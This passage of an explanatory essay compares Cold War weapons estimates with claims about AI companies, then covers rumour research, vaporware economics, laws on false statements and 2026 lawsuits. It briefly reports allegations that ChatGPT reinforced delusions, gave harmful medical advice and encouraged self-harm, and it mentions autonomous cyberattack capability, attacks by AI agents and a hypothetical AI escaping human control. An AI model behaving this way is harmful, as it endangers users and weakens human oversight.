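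A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and began to reveal details of the Soviet biological weapons programme, according to the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). Moscow kept denying the programme until President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Zilinskas writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that even managers in the civilian part of the programme didn't know how the leadership made its decisions.

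Outsiders also had a plausible reason to doubt that Soviet biologists could make advanced genetic weapons, since the government had suppressed modern genetics under Stalin. Zilinskas argues that the resulting weakness in genetics helped to create the programme, because biologists used the promise of new weapons to get money for rebuilding their field. Someone who judged Soviet ability only by its published science would have missed this motive.

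The hidden Soviet germ warfare programme was larger than outsiders knew, but it may have posed less danger to American cities than its size suggests. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a Soviet plan to follow nuclear strikes with waves of plague. Leitenberg said, however, that the Soviets apparently had no working way to deliver the agents to the United States. He also warned that the famous defector Ken Alibek was right about some things and wrong about others, including a claim that the Soviets had armed long-range missiles with germs.

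### How far AI claims resemble arms estimates

ICBM launchers are easy to define, but people still miscounted them by mixing types of missile. People later made a similar mistake when they guessed at DeepSeek's supply of Nvidia chips and mixed different types of chip. An AI model's capability is harder to measure than chips or power stations, which can be counted, because it has no natural unit. This is one reason estimates of China's lag in months vary so widely. Safeguards are even harder to measure than capability.

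Satellite images eventually settled the dispute over the missile gap because launch sites were large and easy to recognise. A training run inside a data centre is harder to identify from outside. In this respect it is more like Soviet biological weapons work, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

The Air Force consistently gained from high estimates of Soviet strength, so a careful reader could at least tell the direction of its bias. An AI company can gain from either high or low estimates of its competitors. It may describe a foreign competitor as close behind when it asks for export controls, then tell investors that a domestic competitor is short of computing power. To judge the direction of its bias, readers have to ask whom the company was trying to persuade.

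Some AI claims have met a serious check much sooner than the Cold War ones did, but claims about safeguards have not.

| Claim | Made in | First strong check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviets are building a large bomber fleet | 1955 | 1958, from production evidence and U-2 photographs | About 3 years |
| The Soviets could soon have 500 ICBMs | November 1957 | September 1961, from satellites and a spy | Nearly 4 years |
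| The Soviets have no biological weapons | 1972 | 1989, from a defector | About 17 years |
| Claude Mythos Preview can carry out cyberattacks by itself | April 2026 | April 2026, from British government tests | Less than a month |
| OpenAI's Pentagon safeguards are mostly "safety theater" | February 2026 | None by the end of November 2026 | At least 9 months |

In both fields, some decisions could not be fully reversed after the beliefs behind them changed. The United States could have dismantled surplus missiles, but it could not recover the money spent on them or take back what it had told Moscow. An AI company can restore a safeguard on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on one whose files it has published.

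The comparison fails most clearly because AI developers sell their products. OpenAI can test Anthropic's newest public model on the day of its release, whereas the Americans could not buy a Soviet missile and test it. Khrushchev's bluff lasted more than two years, but customers will soon complain if a developer exaggerates what its product can do. Soviet engineers also had to defect to take their knowledge to a rival, which AI employees do when they move between companies.

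The effects of a false belief may differ too. In the race models discussed earlier, a developer that overestimates its rival cuts its precautions, whereas the United States mainly responded to the supposed gaps by building more weapons. The Cold War cases are therefore better evidence of how such beliefs form and persist than of how they affect safety. They most closely resemble AI development when the beliefs concern unreleased models or precautions inside a company's laboratories.

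## Rumours, product announcements and false statements in markets

Intelligence agencies spent years checking claims about Soviet weapons, but people usually hear claims about AI companies from news reports, posts or colleagues, and decide within minutes whether to believe, repeat or trade on them. Psychologists have studied how such claims spread, and economists have measured how they affect share prices. The law punishes some false statements, with different rules for a company's claims about itself and its claims about a rival.

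### Why rumours spread

In 1947 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed what they called the basic law of rumour:

R ≈ i × a

Allport and Postman proposed that the amount of rumour in circulation depends on how important the subject is to the people concerned, multiplied by how ambiguous the evidence is. Their formula therefore predicts no rumours about a subject that nobody cares about, or one on which the evidence is clear. They adapted it from earlier research on prediction rather than deriving it from data on rumours, and later researchers found importance hard to measure. As a rough description, it fits frontier AI well, since a lot of money depends on evidence that is mostly secret.

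People also use rumours to work out what is going on. *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2007) describes how people who lack or distrust official information suggest explanations to each other and discuss them. When General Motors announced that it would close a plant in Michigan but gave no details, workers said that it would stay open to build a different car, or that the Japanese would take it over. Such guesses are sometimes right. In the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, some people guessed that the Allies had burned the city with a fine mist of petrol, but others guessed correctly that the bomb released energy by splitting small particles.

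The evidence on whether anxiety makes people spread rumours is mixed. In the experiment in *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, students waited to retake an examination orally. Half of them watched a classmate fail, while the others looked through easy sample questions. The anxious students repeated rumours more eagerly. But in *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2006) found that how much anxiety a rumour caused typically had no overall effect on whether people repeated it. They looked at which rumours each person passed on about two real events, a student's sudden death from meningitis and the sniper shootings around Washington. People mainly repeated what they believed. Belief mattered most for the most frightening rumours, although earlier theorists had expected it to matter less when people were afraid.

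Repetition makes a statement easier to believe, whether or not it is true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have replicated it in dozens of experiments. Belief increases most the second time someone sees or hears the statement. *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* reports that repetition can increase belief however many people repeat the statement. When other websites copy one anonymous story about an AI laboratory, the copies add almost no evidence, but they are still likely to make readers more convinced.

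People may also act on rumours they say they don't believe. In *Rumor and prediction*, DiFonzo and Bordia had volunteers trade shares in a computer game while reading news or rumours. The volunteers rated the rumours as not credible and denied being influenced by them, but traded on them as if they were news. They also followed the profitable strategy of buying low and selling high less closely than players who saw neither news nor rumours. DiFonzo and Bordia argue that a rumour gives people an explanation for an unpredictable price movement, so they expect the movement to continue. An investor who dismisses a rumour about a rival's new model may therefore still be trading on it.

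### Takeover rumours

Takeover rumours are among the few kinds that researchers can check in large numbers against what happened later, because a company either receives a public bid or it doesn't. In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura (2015) collected 501 takeover rumours about 354 companies from 2000 to 2011 and traced each to the first article that reported it. They counted a rumour as accurate if anyone made a public bid for the company within a year, even if the deal later fell through.

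By that generous standard, 167 of the 501 rumours (33 per cent) came true. About 16 per cent came true within a month, 15 per cent came true and named the right bidder, and only 8 per cent named the right bidder and came true within a month. Some of the other rumours may have been accurate reports of negotiations that failed in private. Ahern and Sosyura checked whether this distorted their results, and found that the features that predicted accuracy did not also predict failed negotiations.

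Share prices moved before anyone could know which rumours were accurate. The table shows returns on the rumoured targets' shares after subtracting the overall market's movement.

| | All rumours | Rumours that came true | Rumours that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | +4.3% | +6.9% | +3.0% |
| Following 20 trading days | | Further gains | −2.7% |

Investors could partly tell accurate rumours from inaccurate ones, since the accurate ones moved prices more than twice as much on the first day. But they overestimated the average rumour, and its target lost 1.4 per cent over the next ten days. From 20 trading days before publication to 20 days after, the targets of inaccurate rumours ended up about where they had started.

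A price movement also gives an estimate of how likely investors think a rumour is. If r₀ is the return on the day of the rumour and rₐ is the return the shares would earn if a bid came, then

p = r₀ / rₐ.

If a bid would raise the price by 20 per cent and the shares rise by 5 per cent, investors are acting as if the rumour had a 25 per cent chance of being true. Ahern and Sosyura used this formula to look for features of articles that still predicted accuracy after they had allowed for that probability, which would mean that the market had not fully taken those features into account.

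They found that rumours were more likely to come true if the article mentioned a specific price, discussed possible bidders and described negotiations at an advanced stage, and less likely if it used many words such as "maybe" and "appears". Reporters were more accurate if they were older, had a journalism degree or specialised in the target's industry. Rumours about large, famous companies were less accurate, as one would expect if newspapers apply a lower standard to stories that many people will read. The use of anonymous sources did little to distinguish accurate rumours from inaccurate ones, because 92 per cent of the articles relied on them.

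If the same pattern holds for AI, readers should be especially careful with stories about OpenAI and Anthropic, which attract wide interest, and should trust a reporter who has covered the industry for years more than one who has not. Specific detail is a less reliable sign, because a reporter who names a takeover price will soon be shown to be wrong if no bid comes, but one who gives an exact number for a rival's secret chips may never have to defend it.

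According to Boston College, researchers who followed more than 300 merger rumours on Twitter between 2009 and 2014 found that heavily tweeted rumours were no more likely to come true than others.

#### Who profits from a rumour

Trading on a rumour can make sense even if nobody can verify it. HEC Paris' *Why investors trade unverified rumors* describes a model in which an investor knows a share's true value but cannot wait long for the price to reflect it. That investor has a reason to share the information honestly, which gives other investors some reason to trust the message even if they don't know where it came from.

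Honest rumours can still leave the price wrong. Van Bommel's *Rumors* (2003) models an investor with good information but little money. Suppose she knows that a share trading at $100 is worth $110. She buys what she can afford and then spreads word that there is good news, without saying how good. Because the rumour is vague, her followers sometimes bid the price up to $120, and she sells to them at a second profit. Followers also gain on average, at the expense of people who have to trade for other reasons. Both models assume that the person who starts the rumour knows something, which is doubtful when someone outside an AI company is guessing what happens inside it.

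### Products announced before they exist

Vaporware is a product that its maker announces long before it is ready, and sometimes never releases. Many such announcements are honest mistakes, because programmers often underestimate how long a project will take. Others may be attempts to keep competitors out. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao modelled an established firm that can announce an early release date to discourage a rival from entering its market. They concluded from data on the software industry that some firms had done this intentionally.

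In a hypothetical example, an established firm announces a product, and a rival must decide whether to spend $10 million developing a competing one. The rival would earn $30 million if the firm delivers late, but only $5 million if it delivers on time. If the rival thinks the chance of timely delivery is p, it expects to earn 30 − 25p million dollars, so it stays out once p exceeds 80 per cent. If its estimate was 50 per cent before the announcement, the announcement will deter it only if a firm that will deliver on time is more than four times as likely to make it as one that will not. If the firm is known for announcing everything early, the announcement is about equally likely in either case and will not deter the rival.

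Announcements can also backfire. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models two firms that are unsure whether a new product will sell, each with its own private assessment. If an established firm announces the product, it may convince its rival that the market is worth entering, so it has a reason to say nothing until the launch.

Established firms have another reason to hesitate, because customers who wait for the new product stop buying the old one. Suppose an announcement persuades a fifth of all buyers to wait. For every 100 sales in the market, a firm with a 10 per cent share loses 2 and its competitors lose 18, while a firm with a 70 per cent share loses 14 and its competitors lose 6. Bao (2008), in *Vaporware*, weighs a firm's own losses against its competitors' and concludes that misleading announcements are profitable only for firms with a low enough market share, contrary to the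 usual view that dominant firms make them.

#### How AI announcements compare

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year, but it never released a model of that name. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had been too optimistic, had changed its plans or had wanted customers to wait. To find out, they would need to know what managers believed in June, and the best evidence of that is the company's internal schedules.

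AI developers can also cite safety as a reason for delay, which the software studies did not consider. OpenAI cited it for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company with technical problems could give the same reason, and only someone with inside access could contradict it. Claude Mythos Preview had limited distribution, but it was a real product that partners were already using when Anthropic announced it.

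Announcing a product early is less likely to make customers delay purchases in AI than it was in boxed software. AI customers often pay by the month or by the token, so they lose little by using today's model and switching when a better one appears. Early announcements are also less likely to deter OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have already spent heavily on chips and staff. As the race models suggest, an exaggerated announcement may instead make established competitors less careful, while discouraging only small companies that have not yet paid for a large training run. Investors may be a more important audience than rivals, because a developer that needs billions of dollars for computing can raise it more easily if they believe its next model is nearly ready.

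### A campaign to promote DeepSeek

In late January 2025, Graphika, a social media analysis company, told Reuters that Chinese state-linked accounts had promoted DeepSeek's new models in the days before American technology shares fell. The accounts, which included those of diplomats, embassies and state media, shared favourable coverage and spread the idea that DeepSeek was challenging American dominance in AI.

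The attribution is fairly secure because many of the accounts openly belonged to the Chinese state. It is much less clear whether the campaign had any effect, since DeepSeek had released a good model that journalists and programmers were already discussing on their own. Sharing true or arguable news about a national champion is also not disinformation. To expose a covert campaign, investigators would need evidence that seemingly separate accounts had a common owner, such as shared registration details or payment records, which usually only the platforms and the police can obtain.

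### What the law punishes

#### Misleading investors

Rule 10b-5, a regulation under American securities law, prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The speaker must have known that the statement was false or been reckless about whether it was true. The rule applies to anyone and to claims about any company. Someone who bets against a chipmaker's shares and then spreads an invented story about a cheap new model would break it. A developer could also break it by knowingly giving its own investors a false figure for a rival's computing power, if the figure mattered to their decision to invest.

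The rule is stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time, which is generally liable for a materially false statement in its registration statement even if the mistake was honest. This encourages the company to disclose every danger it can think of. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, Anthropic warned in its registration statement, as amended on 10 November 2026, that all insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such a warning is easy to include and protects the company from lawsuits, so it is weaker evidence of what managers believe than it first appears.

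#### False advertising about a competitor

The Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and advertising, covers a company's misrepresentations of its own products and of "another person's goods, services, or commercial activities". An injured competitor can sue, but must show that the claim was false or misleading, was likely to influence customers, and appeared in commercial advertising or promotion. The competitor does not have to prove that the advertiser lied, but it cannot sue over vague boasts or opinions.

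Most of the claims in the preceding sections would fail at least one of these tests. Amodei wrote his leaked memo for his own staff, and his figure of 80 per cent "safety theater" was an impression that nobody could prove false. OpenAI's public statement that its Pentagon agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's is closer to advertising, though a court might treat it as part of a political debate.

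The injured company usually has to prove that the claim is false, which is hard when the evidence is in the other company's files. The Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so it can act against an unchecked claim even if the claim might be true. Defamation law also covers false statements about a rival outside advertising, but a well-known company would normally have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it.

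#### Catastrophic risk

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of $30 billion in spring 2026, which is about $1 million every 18 minutes.

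The prohibition covers a developer's statements about its own models and conduct, so an executive who falsely claimed that a competitor's model had escaped human control would not violate it. A competitor clause might create an exception. If a developer used a claim about a rival that it knew was false to justify weakening its safeguards, and announced that it was still following its framework, it would arguably have misled the public about its own compliance.

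| Law | Who can enforce it | Covers claims about a rival? | Honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Securities regulator, investors who traded | Yes, if connected with trading in shares | Exempt unless reckless |
| Rules on registration statements | Investors who bought the shares | Yes, if the claim is in the document | Company generally liable |
| Lanham Act | Businesses that suffered harm | Yes, in commercial advertising | Advertiser liable |
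| Federal Trade Commission Act | The commission | Yes, in advertising | Liable without a reasonable basis |
| State consumer protection laws | State attorneys general, some private plaintiffs | In some states | Varies |
| California's frontier AI law | California's attorney general | No | Exempt if reasonable |

None of these laws is well suited to claims that companies make to officials. Lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime, but a company that makes an unfounded claim to the government about a competitor usually breaks no law if it believes the claim.

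### The lawsuits of autumn 2026

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that the company misled consumers by presenting ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states claim that ChatGPT encourages users to trust it and can reinforce delusions, give harmful medical advice and encourage self-harm. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. They also want a court to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

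Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them. No court had established any of the allegations when the states filed. Texas has separately sued OpenAI and Altman under its deceptive trade practices law, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. That law also prohibits disparaging another business with false statements of fact, but the Texas suit, like the others, concerns what OpenAI said about its own product.

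Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They are asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The groups allege that the companies create a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems, and that this violates California's law against unfair competition. Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they have lost money or property, which is probably why the groups say they had to divert resources from other work.

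The states allege in their lawsuits that OpenAI's assurances about ChatGPT were misleading, while the advocacy groups rely in theirs on the companies' warnings being true. After listing executives' predictions of disaster, the groups write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." But those predictions are weaker evidence than the groups suggest. Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. The documented attacks by AI agents give the groups better evidence, because they do not depend on what any executive believed.

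The groups sued five competitors at once, so an order in their favour would not let one of the five move ahead while another stopped. Florida sued only OpenAI. In September the state asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI replied that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".
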